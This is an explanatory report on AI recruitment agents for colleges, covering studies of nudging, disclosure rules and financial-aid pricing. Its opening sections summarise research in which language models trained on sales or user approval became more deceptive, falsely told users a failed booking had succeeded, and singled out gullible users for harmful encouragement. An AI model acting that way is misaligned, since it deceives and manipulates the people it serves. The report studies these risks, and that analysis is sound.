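An agent can also change if its vendor trains it on the results of earlier conversations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models that wrote sales pitches for electronics. Each model wrote two pitches for a product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on its winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing.

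| | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama: misleading pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Llama: wins against untrained model | | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen: misleading pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Qwen: wins against untrained model | | 50.1% | 50.5% |

A typical misleading pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Their headline result pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales from one training method with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing from the other. The larger increase for Llama amounts to one additional misleading pitch in about 300. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, so the link between selling and misleading is weak.

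Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The increase in misleading claims was small, but if it applied to the 500,000 conversations that CollegeVine reports, about 1,600 more of them would contain a misleading claim. This is only an illustration, since a recruiting call isn't a product pitch and vendors probably use better models.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the failure. It learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described personal problems, and only 2 percent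 of them were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A deposit is similar to a user's approval, because the student pays it long before they can know whether the advice was good. If an agent misled only 2 percent of students, a college that checked 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of finding no misled students. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, so their results show what training can produce but don't estimate how often it does.

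In a similar experiment in the 2026 customer-service tests, training that rewarded outcomes favorable to the company did not cause a statistically significant increase in lying, and training for honesty reduced it. Training on sales results can therefore make a model more deceptive, but does not always do so.

### Five ways an agent could harm students

First, an agent could learn in conversation that a student has no other offer, and the college could then lower the student's aid. A revenue target gives a direct reason to do this, while an enrollment target alone does so only if aid is limited and the savings can attract someone else. Biró and colleagues say that colleges have "local market power" over applicants who would come without funding because they have no option they like better. In their simulations, using this power filled more places when the college had better information about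 students' price sensitivity.

A friendly agent could find out how price-sensitive a student is by asking, and pass the answer to the college. Biró and colleagues point out that basing aid on price sensitivity gives students a reason to misrepresent it, so a student with a good school counselor might learn to mention rival offers, while one without such advice would answer honestly and pay more. Colleges already set prices by predicted sensitivity, but the idea that they would use conversations to predict it is an inference from what the products could do.

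An agent could also leave out cheaper options. Human recruiters have done worse: at a college in California, they told the GAO's applicants that courses costing $14,000 were good value, when the same courses cost $520 elsewhere. AI experiments show that similar steering works in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a search engine ranked the sponsored titles higher, 22.4 percent of people chose one. The share was 26.8 percent when a chat agent did no more than list them first, and 61.2 percent when it had instructions to promote them, so the persuasion mattered much more than the chat format.

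Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the persuasive agent reported noticing any bias. In an earlier experiment, described in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot's steering changed the choices of 36 percent of participants. The effect on students would probably be smaller, because people choose a college far more carefully than a free e-book and usually talk to family and teachers first.

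Salvi and colleagues told their agents to persuade. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) instead studied an AI travel agent that had been told it was selling for commission. Simulated travelers considered the same trip twice, once with the agent's message and once with a bare list of facts. The message led to 7.7 more acceptances per 100 sessions with one simulated traveler and 3.5 more with another. Liu used cases in which the traveler was close to undecided, where a message is most likely to matter. Some of the difference could also come from ordinary enthusiasm rather than the commission, because the bare list had no sales language.

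Third, an agent could create false urgency by inventing a deadline or warning that places are running out when they aren't. This pushes students to commit before comparing offers, whereas reminders of real deadlines are useful. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* provides the closest AI evidence. It found coercion in 90 percent of the lies told to customers who wanted to cancel subscriptions, though that figure includes lies the researchers had asked for. The risk of false urgency from recruitment agents is an inference from these results.

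The agent might also neglect students who are unlikely to enroll. Colleges already use predicted probabilities to decide where staff should spend their time. Another text from an agent costs almost nothing, but the agent also refers students to human counselors, who have limited time. Suppose a counselor's call would raise one student's chance of enrolling from 3 to 6 percent and another's from 40 to 50 percent. An agent with an enrollment target would have reason to favor the second student, even if the first has no other route to college and would gain far more from enrolling. Human staff have been shown to set priorities this way, but it is unknown whether agents do.

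Finally, an agent could invite applications from students the college will almost certainly reject. More applications lower a college's acceptance rate, which makes it look more selective. *Recruit to Reject?* (2019), by the economists Peter Arcidiacono, Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom, examined Harvard's admissions data and found that the university encouraged applications from many students, especially African Americans, who had effectively no chance of getting in. Such students lose time and effort they could have put into a more realistic application, and perhaps a fee.

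A target for submitted applications gives an agent a reason to encourage applications from students who are likely to be rejected, and Element451 includes submitting an application among its sample goals. An enrollment target doesn't create this incentive, since rejected applicants can't enroll. The practice is documented among human admissions offices but only inferred for AI agents.

### What holds agents back

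Several current models rarely or never lied in the tests, even when lying would have helped the company, which is a strong reason to doubt that AI recruiters will behave like the worst human ones. But this honesty mainly protects students from false statements. Without lying, an agent can still fail to mention a cheaper college, lower a student's aid or call someone else first.

An agent's behavior also depends on the objective it is given. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) put AI sellers in a market where they knew more than the buyers about what the buyers needed, much as a college knows more than an applicant about its own programs. Fraud was widespread when the sellers had no stated objective or a selfish one, but it mostly disappeared when their objective included the buyers' interests. Making sellers liable also stopped them from providing less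 than the buyer needed.

Colleges also have reputations to protect, which is why Robert Gould at Augsburg thinks honest advice benefits them. Reputation works best at keeping sellers honest when customers come back often and can judge what they bought. Students choose a first college only once, and may take years to find out whether they chose well.

Competition could weaken these restraints. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online markets in which AI sellers had reputations and, in some versions, gave warrants, a kind of guarantee. Adding warrants kept deception at or close to zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or financial distress, but during a price war deception was about as common with warrants as without. Colleges that keep raising their discounts to match one another are in something like a price war, though a simulated market is weak evidence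 about how colleges would behave.

None of the published accounts of recruitment agents discussed here documents an agent harming a student in any of these five ways. Most come from vendors and their clients, who have little reason to publish such a case, and the agents are still new. A student who missed a cheaper college because an agent never mentioned it may also not know to complain.

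## When does a nudge help the student rather than the college?

A nudge is a reminder, default or framing that changes what people do without removing options or materially changing prices. Many of a recruitment agent's messages are nudges, from a reminder about a missing form to an announcement of a scholarship with an impressive name. The reminder helps a student finish something they have already decided to do, while the announcement may change which college they pick. The best evidence of helpful nudges comes from a text-message assistant at Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta.

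### Summer melt at Georgia State

In some years Georgia State lost as many as 18 percent of the students who had filed a form committing to enroll. In 2016 it tried Pounce, a texting assistant built by AdmitHub. Researchers took 7,489 admitted students who had agreed to receive texts and randomly chose half of them to hear from Pounce between April and August. The other half went through the university's usual process. About a quarter of the students had already committed to Georgia State, and the researchers randomized this group separately because they expected the texts to affect it differently.

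Pounce used the university's records to send FAFSA reminders only to students who had not yet filed. The assistant answered common questions automatically and emailed the rest to admissions staff. Its stock of answers grew from about 250 to more than a thousand over the summer. Pounce stopped texting students who said they planned to enroll elsewhere. Students received an average of 43 texts each; 85 percent replied at least once, and fewer than 7 percent opted out.

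| | Already committed | Not committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students in the trial | 1,948 | 5,541 |
| Enrolled at Georgia State without Pounce | 84.6% | 24.9% |
| Effect on enrollment at Georgia State | +3.3 points | +0.6 points |
| Effect on enrollment at two-year colleges | −1.3 points | −0.2 points |
| Effect on enrollment at any college | +1.4 points | +0.8 points |

Only the effects of +3.3 and −1.3 points are statistically significant. The 3.3-point gain, also the main result of *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College*, means that the number of committed students who did not enroll fell by about a fifth. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 6 points.

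For the committed students, the university's target and their own interests mostly coincided. They had already chosen Georgia State, and losing their place over the remaining paperwork would have helped neither them nor the university. Those who got the texts were 4 percentage points more likely to send in a final transcript and 5 points less likely to have their registration blocked over immunization records. For the university, the software cost $7 to $15 per student, or at most about $53,000 a year for an entering class of 3,500, and the researchers calculated that it would bring in about 116 additional students.

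An estimated 46 of the 116 students would otherwise have gone to a two-year college, and 70 would not have enrolled anywhere. The figure of 70 is less certain than it looks, because the trial's direct estimate for enrollment at any college, 1.4 percentage points, works out to only 49 students in a class of that size and could be due to chance.

The texts also led more students to borrow. Among students who had committed to the college, the share who accepted a federal Stafford loan rose 7 percentage points, from 37.5 percent. Borrowing helps a student who can't attend without the loan and goes on to graduate. But choosing a college is a separate decision from how much to borrow, and the trial did not track whether these students graduated.

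An earlier campaign followed students for longer. In 2012 Ben Castleman and Lindsay Page texted recent high-school graduates in Massachusetts and Texas about the steps they still had to take before college, and more of them enrolled. *A Response to “Texting Nudges Harm Degree Completion”*, which Castleman and Page wrote for Education Next, reports that in the one group they could track for six years, the effect on earning any degree was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Students who had shown a stronger intention to go to college were 9 points more likely to have a bachelor's degree after five years, though Castleman and Page call that analysis exploratory. They were answering Jay Greene, who had pointed to slightly lower degree rates after four years in a larger sample, but four years is too short to settle the question. Still, the results are a reason not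 to treat a rise in enrollment as proof of benefit, even when the students had already chosen to go.

### Nudges after students arrive

Georgia State has since used the same kind of assistant with enrolled students. Page, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Conditions Under Which College Students Can Be Responsive to Text-Based Nudging*, propose that outreach works best when it comes from a source students trust, when data show it is relevant to the recipient, and when it concerns a well-defined task the student has to complete. They ran two experiments, with 13,657 and 11,561 students. As they expected, the texts helped most with discrete administrative tasks such as filing aid forms.

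Coursework is harder to improve with nudges because it takes steady effort over months. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026) randomized 1,568 students in an online government course and 915 in online microeconomics. Half of them got two or three texts a week about due dates, missing work and tutoring. The texts raised the share earning an A or B by 4 percentage points, from 61 percent. They had no significant effect overall on numeric grades or on the share who failed, got a D or withdrew, and no effect on other courses or the following semester. In microeconomics, women who got the texts finished with grades 7 points higher than women who didn't, while men's grades did not change. Subgroup results like this one often fail to repeat, and there was no similar effect in the government course.

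These gains are modest, and other researchers have found less. In *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging*, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic tested online and text-message programs on nearly 25,000 students at three campuses. None significantly improved academic results, although coaching helped somewhat with mental health and study time.

Nearly every student in a course wants to pass it, so reminders about assignments serve the student's aim. Reducing course drops less clearly benefits students. In microeconomics, the texts cut early drops by 3 percentage points, from 8 percent. Georgia State wanted fewer drops because students need these courses to graduate. But students can drop a course without penalty in the first two weeks, and that may be the right decision for someone who is badly overloaded.

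### Why national reminders did nothing

The early successes led governments and nonprofits to try texting on a much larger scale. *Nudging at scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized trials of reminders to apply for financial aid, which together reached more than 800,000 students. In one trial, the Common App contacted low-income and first-generation high-school seniors by email, text and post. In the other, a state agency texted people who had used its college application website. The messages varied in case one approach worked better. Some stressed the money available, some appealed to students' sense of themselves as future college students, and some prompted students to plan when to fill in the form. Some also offered help from an adviser.

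None of these versions affected college enrollment or the aid students received, and the trials were large enough to detect very small effects. Phone carriers' spam filters blocked about 28 percent of the Common App's scheduled texts. That weakens the test of texting a little, but those students also got emails, and the state campaign had no effect either.

Bird and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why local campaigns had done better. Students may pay more attention to a sender who knows them. National messages were also more generic, and by 2016 students may have known more about aid applications, so fewer needed a reminder. The trials can't separate these explanations. Castleman, who worked on both the early and the national campaigns, adds in Behavioral Scientist's *Why Aren't Text Message Interventions Designed to Boost College Success Working at Scale?* that texting had become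 an ordinary marketing channel, so each message got less attention. He contrasts reminders with a program in which tax preparers at H&R Block filled in much of the aid form from a family's tax return and helped with the rest. This reduced the family's work, while a text usually only reminds them to do it.

Georgia State's uncommitted students offer a useful check on these explanations. They heard from a university they had applied to, and the texts drew on their own records, yet their enrollment barely changed. A familiar sender and personal details were evidently not enough. What set the committed students apart was that they wanted to attend and had specific tasks left to do. (They also received about twice as many texts, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

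In another pair of trials, the national campaign seems to have made students less likely to enroll. *Nudges, Not Sales Pitches*, an article in The Elective, describes monthly texts from the nonprofit uAspire inviting more than 70,000 students at over 700 high schools to ask an adviser about college. On-time enrollment fell by just over one percentage point. The College Board, which published the article, was a partner in the work. In Texas, counselors at 72 high schools texted their own students every week or two, and more students applied for aid and attended public universities in the state.

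The researchers suspect that uAspire's advisers, who discuss the costs of college as well as the benefits, dissuaded some students from attending risky colleges. If so, the campaign may have helped those students. Enrollment figures alone can't show whether it did, because they would be the same if the texts had discouraged students who would have thrived.

### A name and a big first year

Other nudges work on the choice between colleges, and here students can lose a great deal. In an analysis published in 2004, two economists used the College Admissions Project, a survey of high-achieving high-school students, to estimate how features of an offer affect which college a student picks. Their model gives each college that admitted the student a score v, a weighted sum of its features, and sets the probability of choosing college j at

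e^(vⱼ) / Σ e^(vₖ)

where the sum runs over all the colleges that admitted the student. The economists fitted the weights to students' actual choices, as in a yield model.

For a grant of a given size, calling it a scholarship multiplied the odds that the student would choose the college by 1.86, enough to raise a 10 percent chance of enrolling to 17 percent. Colleges tended to name their smaller grants, so the name was probably not just a sign of more money. Paying more of the grant in the first year multiplied the odds by 1.48. Loans attracted students almost as strongly as grants did, although students have to pay loans back.

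Front-loading a grant costs the college little. A grant of $4,000 a year and a grant of $10,000 followed by three years at $2,000 both total $16,000. The economists calculated that the front-loaded grant costs the college only $654 more, because the college pays sooner, but that matching its effect with a larger grant spread evenly would take another $4,435 a year. They warn against taking these figures literally. The students in the survey were also very likely to finish college. A grant that drops by $8,000 after the first year is riskier for students who might not finish or who budget on the first-year price.

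To find out whether students had chosen well, the economists removed all aid from the model and predicted where each student would have gone. They compared the value of the aid with what the student gave up to get it, mainly spending on teaching.

| | Students who gained from responding to aid | Students who lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all students | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| Average aid per year | $11,534 | $2,793 |
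| Change in teaching spending per year | −$26 | −$14,538 |
| Change in lifetime value | +$44,075 | −$76,096 |

The remaining 30 percent would have made the same choice without aid, mostly because they had received little or none. The students who lost out had accepted a small grant from a college that spent far less on teaching than the one they would otherwise have attended.

The $76,096 depends on the assumption that every extra dollar spent on teaching earns the student 7 percent a year for 40 years. At half that return, the average loss would still be roughly $35,000. More seriously, teaching budgets may not raise earnings in this way at all, since expensive colleges also attract students who would do well anywhere. The survey is also about a generation old. But the Adams Scholarship, another small award with a formal name, gives much stronger evidence of the same kind of loss.

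The word "scholarship" did not significantly sway students whose parents had high incomes or had attended very selective colleges. Among parents of the students who made the costliest choices, those who left comments mostly described the aid process as bewildering, and only 6.9 percent wrote that they couldn't afford the college their child preferred. So these nudges seem to work best on families with the least experience of college. A recruitment agent could learn this pattern from enrollment results.

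### Deadlines and expiring offers

Colleges need deadlines because they have to know how many students are coming, and because applicants on a waiting list can't get a place until others decline theirs. But even a genuine deadline can hurt students if it falls before their other offers arrive.

Suppose that enrolling at College A would leave a student $10,000 better off than not going to college, and that College B will send its aid offer in three weeks. There is a 40 percent chance that B's offer will be worth $18,000 to her and a 60 percent chance that it will be worth $4,000. If she can wait, she will take the better offer, worth an average of 0.4 × $18,000 + 0.6 × $10,000 = $13,200. If A's offer expires tomorrow, accepting it is worth $10,000 and turning it down is worth only $9,600 on average, so she should accept. The deadline raises A's chance of enrolling her from 60 to 100 percent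 and costs her an average of $3,200.

The student has made no mistake here, so explaining the tactic to her would not help. An offer that expires also removes an option, so it is stronger than a nudge.

A softer version keeps the place open but adds a bonus for committing early. If A offers an extra $1,000 to students who commit by tomorrow, she would get $11,000 by accepting and $13,200 on average by waiting, so she should wait. The bonus would have to exceed $3,200 to be worth taking. But to work this out, she has to estimate the value of an offer she hasn't seen, while the $1,000 is certain. Students who are influenced by the name of a grant may well be influenced by a countdown too.

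### When an agent can argue back

Pounce sent reminders and gave mostly pre-written answers. Current recruitment agents can ask undecided students what is holding them back and respond to what they say, so Pounce's near-zero effect on uncommitted students in 2016 is weak evidence about what agents can do now. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an agent told to promote sponsored titles got far more people to choose one than a search engine did. But a search engine is easy to outperform, and the result doesn't show how the agent would compare with a good human salesperson.

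An agent could have a larger total effect than human counselors even if each conversation were less persuasive. Marquette University has about 16,000 prospective students for every counselor. Suppose a counselor talks to 1,000 of them and changes the minds of 10 percent, while an agent talks to all 16,000 and changes the minds of 2 percent. The counselor would affect 100 students and the agent 320. The content of an agent's messages can therefore matter more than its skill. Counselors also differ from one another, so one counselor's bad habit reaches only some students, while a misleading line that works could spread to every conversation an agent has.

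### Four questions to ask of a message

The trials and the survey suggest four questions for telling helpful messages from harmful ones:

- Has the student already made the choice that the message affects?
- Would the student endorse the message if they knew its purpose?
- Does it leave the student able to compare offers?
- Does the college also send it when it lowers enrollment?

The question about endorsement follows the principle that nudges should help people carry out their own intentions or pursue things they see as beneficial. Writing in Behavioral Scientist, Castleman attributes this principle to the economist Richard Thaler. The table applies all four questions to invented messages.

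| Message | Already chosen? | Would endorse it? | Can still compare? | Sent when it lowers enrollment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your immunization form is missing. Upload it here so you can register." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely arises |
| "You've won the Founders Scholarship: $10,000 for your first year!" | No | No | Poorly | No |
| "Your deposit is due in ten days. Tell us if you need longer to compare offers." | No | Yes | Yes | Depends who gets it |
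| "After grants and federal loans, you would still need $15,500 a year. Check your other offers before you pay a deposit." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The immunization reminder goes to a student who has paid a deposit, and similar messages worked at Georgia State. It would stop being helpful if the texts kept coming after the student had changed their mind about enrolling. A reminder to accept a loan would need more care, even for this student, because it affects whether they borrow.

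In the second message, the college gives the award to everyone with the same grades and cuts it to $2,000 after the first year. A student who knew that the name and timing were meant to make $4,000 a year look bigger would probably resent it. The college could fix the message by stating the amount for all four years and the remaining price.

The wording of the deposit reminder is fine, but wording alone doesn't determine whether the reminder helps the student. An agent with an enrollment target might offer extra time only to students who have no other offers, since giving it to the rest risks losing them. Each student would receive an honest, polite text, but the students who most needed time to compare offers wouldn't hear about the extra time. To notice this, someone would have to check which students received which version.

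The last message is meant to influence a choice the student has not yet made, so it would fail if nudges were acceptable only after the student had decided. It passes the other three questions because it gives the student a reason to compare. Baylor has similarly contacted incoming students with large funding gaps to discuss cheaper routes. An agent that learned only from enrollment results would soon stop sending this message, just as it would have dropped uAspire's advice about costs.

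## Does disclosure protect students?

A college could tell a student four things before they rely on a recruitment agent: that the agent is an AI, that it works for the college and is judged on enrollment, that personal data helped set the aid offer, and what the degree will cost in full. Different laws cover each disclosure, and they cover most of the four weakly. Many experiments on disclosure measured whether a notice changed what people bought or believed, but few measured whether people ended up better off.

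### What a student learns from Knox's opening

Boyd reports that in demonstrations, Knox College's "Sarah" identified itself as an AI recruiter, then said it was calling to learn about the student's preferences and "help you decide if Knox could be a good fit". Bhaskara of CollegeVine told Boyd that identifying the agent as an AI was important for transparency.

| What a college could disclose | What Sarah's opening contains |
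| --- | --- |
| The speaker is an AI | A plain statement at the start |
| It works for the college, which judges it on enrollment | The word "recruiter" and the college's name, but nothing about targets |
| Personal data can affect the price | Nothing |
| The full cost of the degree | Nothing |

Knox could hardly quote a net price on a first call, before the student has applied for aid. The other gaps matter during the call itself. It opens with an offer to help the student decide, which sounds like impartial advice, followed by a question about what matters most to them. A student who answers that money is tight doesn't know whether the college will store that answer or how it might use it. There is no evidence that Knox uses such answers to set aid, but a student couldn't tell from the opening whether a college does.

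Identifying the agent as an AI may even make students less guarded. Nathan Ament, who runs enrollment at Knox, told Boyd that students may worry about saying something wrong to a counselor, but that this fear "goes out the window" once they know they are talking to an AI. This is only his impression from demonstrations. If he is right, disclosure helps a shy student ask a basic question, but it could hurt one who would otherwise have kept quiet about having no other offers.

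### Saying that the speaker is an AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems meant to talk directly to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act can apply to suppliers outside the EU, so an American college whose agent calls students in Germany would probably need a vendor that complies.

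American law is patchier. California prohibits using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, but the law covers only online communication, which seems to leave out phone calls like Sarah's. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to say so when a consumer clearly asks. Maine requires a notice if a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. These laws were written with businesses in mind, and it is less clear how far they apply to a public or nonprofit college.

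New York's legislature went further and passed a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, arguing that it would also have covered artistic content and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A narrower rule for agents that sell or recruit would be easier to defend against these objections.

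The best-known experiment on AI identification suggests that it can greatly reduce sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

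Customers who knew they were talking to a bot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. They seem to have reacted to the notice out of dislike for machines, not because it helped them judge the offer. Some may have turned down something they would have been glad to have. The calls were also highly structured and took place before most people had talked to a capable AI. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced acceptance less among customers with more experience of AI.

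Later research on persuasion suggests that disclosure has a much weaker effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. Reading a policy message is different from taking a sales call, so this doesn't overturn Luo's result. But students who already use AI in their college search may react more like Gallegos's readers than like Luo's borrowers in 2019.

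### Saying whose interests it serves

Telling a student that a recruitment agent has an enrollment target is more relevant than telling them it is an AI, because a human recruiter with the same target would have the same conflict of interest. US federal phone rules require calls with an artificial voice to identify the responsible business at the start, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A college can meet this requirement by giving its name. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but not how its owner measures success.

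Telling people about a conflict of interest can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely suggested a value to each guesser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the guess was high, and the guessers were told this in only one of them.

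| What advisers earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the guessers more skeptical. The gap between advice and guess grew from $3.35 to $6.02. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00, more than the extra discount, and the guessers earned less than when they did not know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

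Disclosure could lead an AI agent to exaggerate even if the agent has nothing like a guilty conscience. If students who see a disclosure notice discount what the agent tells them, an agent trained on enrollment results could learn that stronger claims work better with those students. No one has shown this happening in recruitment.

Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure works better. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang let advice recipients punish their advisers, and disclosure combined with sanctions reduced the bias. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid the conflict. Those who would have had to disclose it tended to avoid it, and their advice improved. Cain's advisers didn't have that choice, but a college can decide not to judge its agent on enrollment, and having to tell students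 about the target might push it to drop the target.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people who were told about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing would imply that they thought the adviser dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Students may find it easier to turn down a machine than a friendly counselor, though this might not hold for an agent that has been chatting with them for months.

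The closest experiment with a current AI model supports telling people about a chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,500 people in the United Kingdom talked for two to six turns with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. One group saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. Another group saw a notice disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade, and the notice reduced persuasion.

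Salvi and colleagues had less success with a similar idea in their e-book experiment. In one version, they warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and they labeled those titles "Sponsored". They conclude that disclosures modeled on current online shopping standards don't appear to be enough to help people recognize AI persuasion. People may have learned to ignore "Sponsored" labels, or a warning about some products may be too vague to apply to a particular recommendation. A recruitment agent could carry a more specific statement than "AI-generated" or "Sponsored", such as "This AI works for the college, which judges it by how many students enroll", but the effect on students' choices is unknown.

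### Saying that personal data set the price

Since November 10, 2025, New York has required businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". New Yorkers may have seen this notice on food delivery apps. The law was the first of its kind and survived a free-speech challenge, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

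It is unclear whether colleges have to put these words on aid offers. The law, New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025), doesn't mention tuition or scholarships, but its definitions are broad. They cover corporations doing business in New York, services for personal use, and prices that depend on conditions and come from an automated process using personal data. A yield model that helps set individual discounts could qualify, and perhaps a simple program that converts grades into awards could too.

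A college could argue that it charges everyone the same tuition, that a scholarship is a gift, not a price, and that an aid officer, not an algorithm, makes the final decision. But its best argument may be the law's exemption for financial institutions, which applies to the extent that they are subject to the privacy provisions of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial data. The Federal Trade Commission has determined that colleges may qualify as financial institutions under that act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act Postsecondary Institution Data Governance Considerations* (2023). EDUCAUSE's *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLB Act)* adds that colleges satisfy the act's privacy rule if they comply with FERPA, the federal law on student records. A court would have to decide whether the exemption covers a college's pricing or only its lending and similar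 financial services.

Even if the notice applied to aid offers, it would be of limited use. Students with large and small awards would see the same sentence, and they would not learn which data had affected their award or whether similar students were paying less. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, tested disclosures about personalized pricing on online shoppers in Ireland and Chile and reported in 2021 that the disclosures had little effect on what people bought.

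A longer notice might not protect students much better. EAB says it uses up to 200 variables, according to the payments news site PYMNTS, and few families could make sense of such a list, though regulators and researchers could. Lawmakers have asked aid-pricing firms to describe their products and training data and to name the colleges that use those products. Brookings recommends that states try to make public colleges' use of enrollment algorithms more transparent. This kind of disclosure can reveal patterns across thousands of offers that no student could detect from a single offer.

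New York may soon replace its notice requirement with a ban. In June 2026 the legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would prohibit most pricing based on personal data. Governor Hochul has until December 31 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The bill's text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), doesn't mention tuition either, but it removes the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption. It would still allow certain discounts based on personal data if a business discloses the criteria and gives the discount to everyone who meets them. If the ban applied to tuition, a college would struggle to defend secret awards based on predicted price sensitivity. It is less clear whether a published table of merit awards would qualify as a permitted discount.

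Business groups and the state's attorney general already disagree about how many discounts the bill would outlaw, as Clark (2026) reported in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. That dispute is central for colleges because most of their price differences are discounts.

### Showing what the degree will cost

Students need to know the full cost to compare aid offers, but in 2022 most offers did not give it. For *Financial Aid Offers* (2022), GAO drew a random sample of 204 colleges and received 522 offers from 176 of them, all for 2021-22. It checked each offer against ten federal best practices. One is to state a net price, which is the full cost of attendance minus only grants and scholarships.

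GAO estimates that 41 percent of colleges gave no net price and another 50 percent understated it, with a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points. Among all colleges, 38 percent left some costs out of the calculation, and 46 percent subtracted loans or other money that students have to repay or earn. About a third did both. No college in the sample followed all ten practices.

These methods can greatly change the price a family sees. The invented offer in the first section had a net price of $36,000, after $30,000 in grants. If the college had counted only tuition and fees, the price would have appeared to be $16,000. Subtracting the $5,500 federal student loan would have lowered that to $10,500, and subtracting a parent loan for the rest would have lowered it to zero. The family would still have to cover $36,000 from savings, earnings or debt.

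Jon Fansmith of the American Council on Education, which represents colleges, said in Marketplace's *Most financial aid offers lack a net price, GAO reports* (2022) that some colleges highlight aid or play down costs "because they want to make an attractive offer to students".

Federal law generally requires colleges to publish their cost of attendance and to put a net price calculator on their websites. It does not require clear or standard aid offers, except for certain student veterans. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring them and still lists that recommendation as open. As of February 2026, the current Congress had introduced three bills on the subject, one of which would base the rules on tests with consumers. Several hundred colleges have also joined the College Cost Transparency Initiative, a voluntary standard for aid offers, so practice may have improved since GAO collected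 its sample.

Clearer financial aid letters don't necessarily change what students do. Rosinger (2019), in *Can Simplifying Financial Aid Offers Impact College Enrollment and Borrowing?*, studied simplified offers, including through a randomized trial at a public university, and found little effect on average. But a trial at one college is a limited test of a standard letter, because much of the benefit should come from comparing several offers in the same format. Students in such a trial still have to compare one clear letter with whatever other colleges send.

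The way an aid letter presents loans can affect whether students borrow. In *Student Loan Nudges*, Marx and Turner (2019) randomized whether a community college's aid letters listed a loan amount or zero. Both groups could borrow the same amount, but students whose letters listed a loan were about 7 percentage points more likely to take one. Those who borrowed because of the letter earned better grades and more credits. Leaving loans out of a letter can therefore hurt students who need them. Listing loans separately, below the net price, tells students about them without making the college look cheaper than it is.

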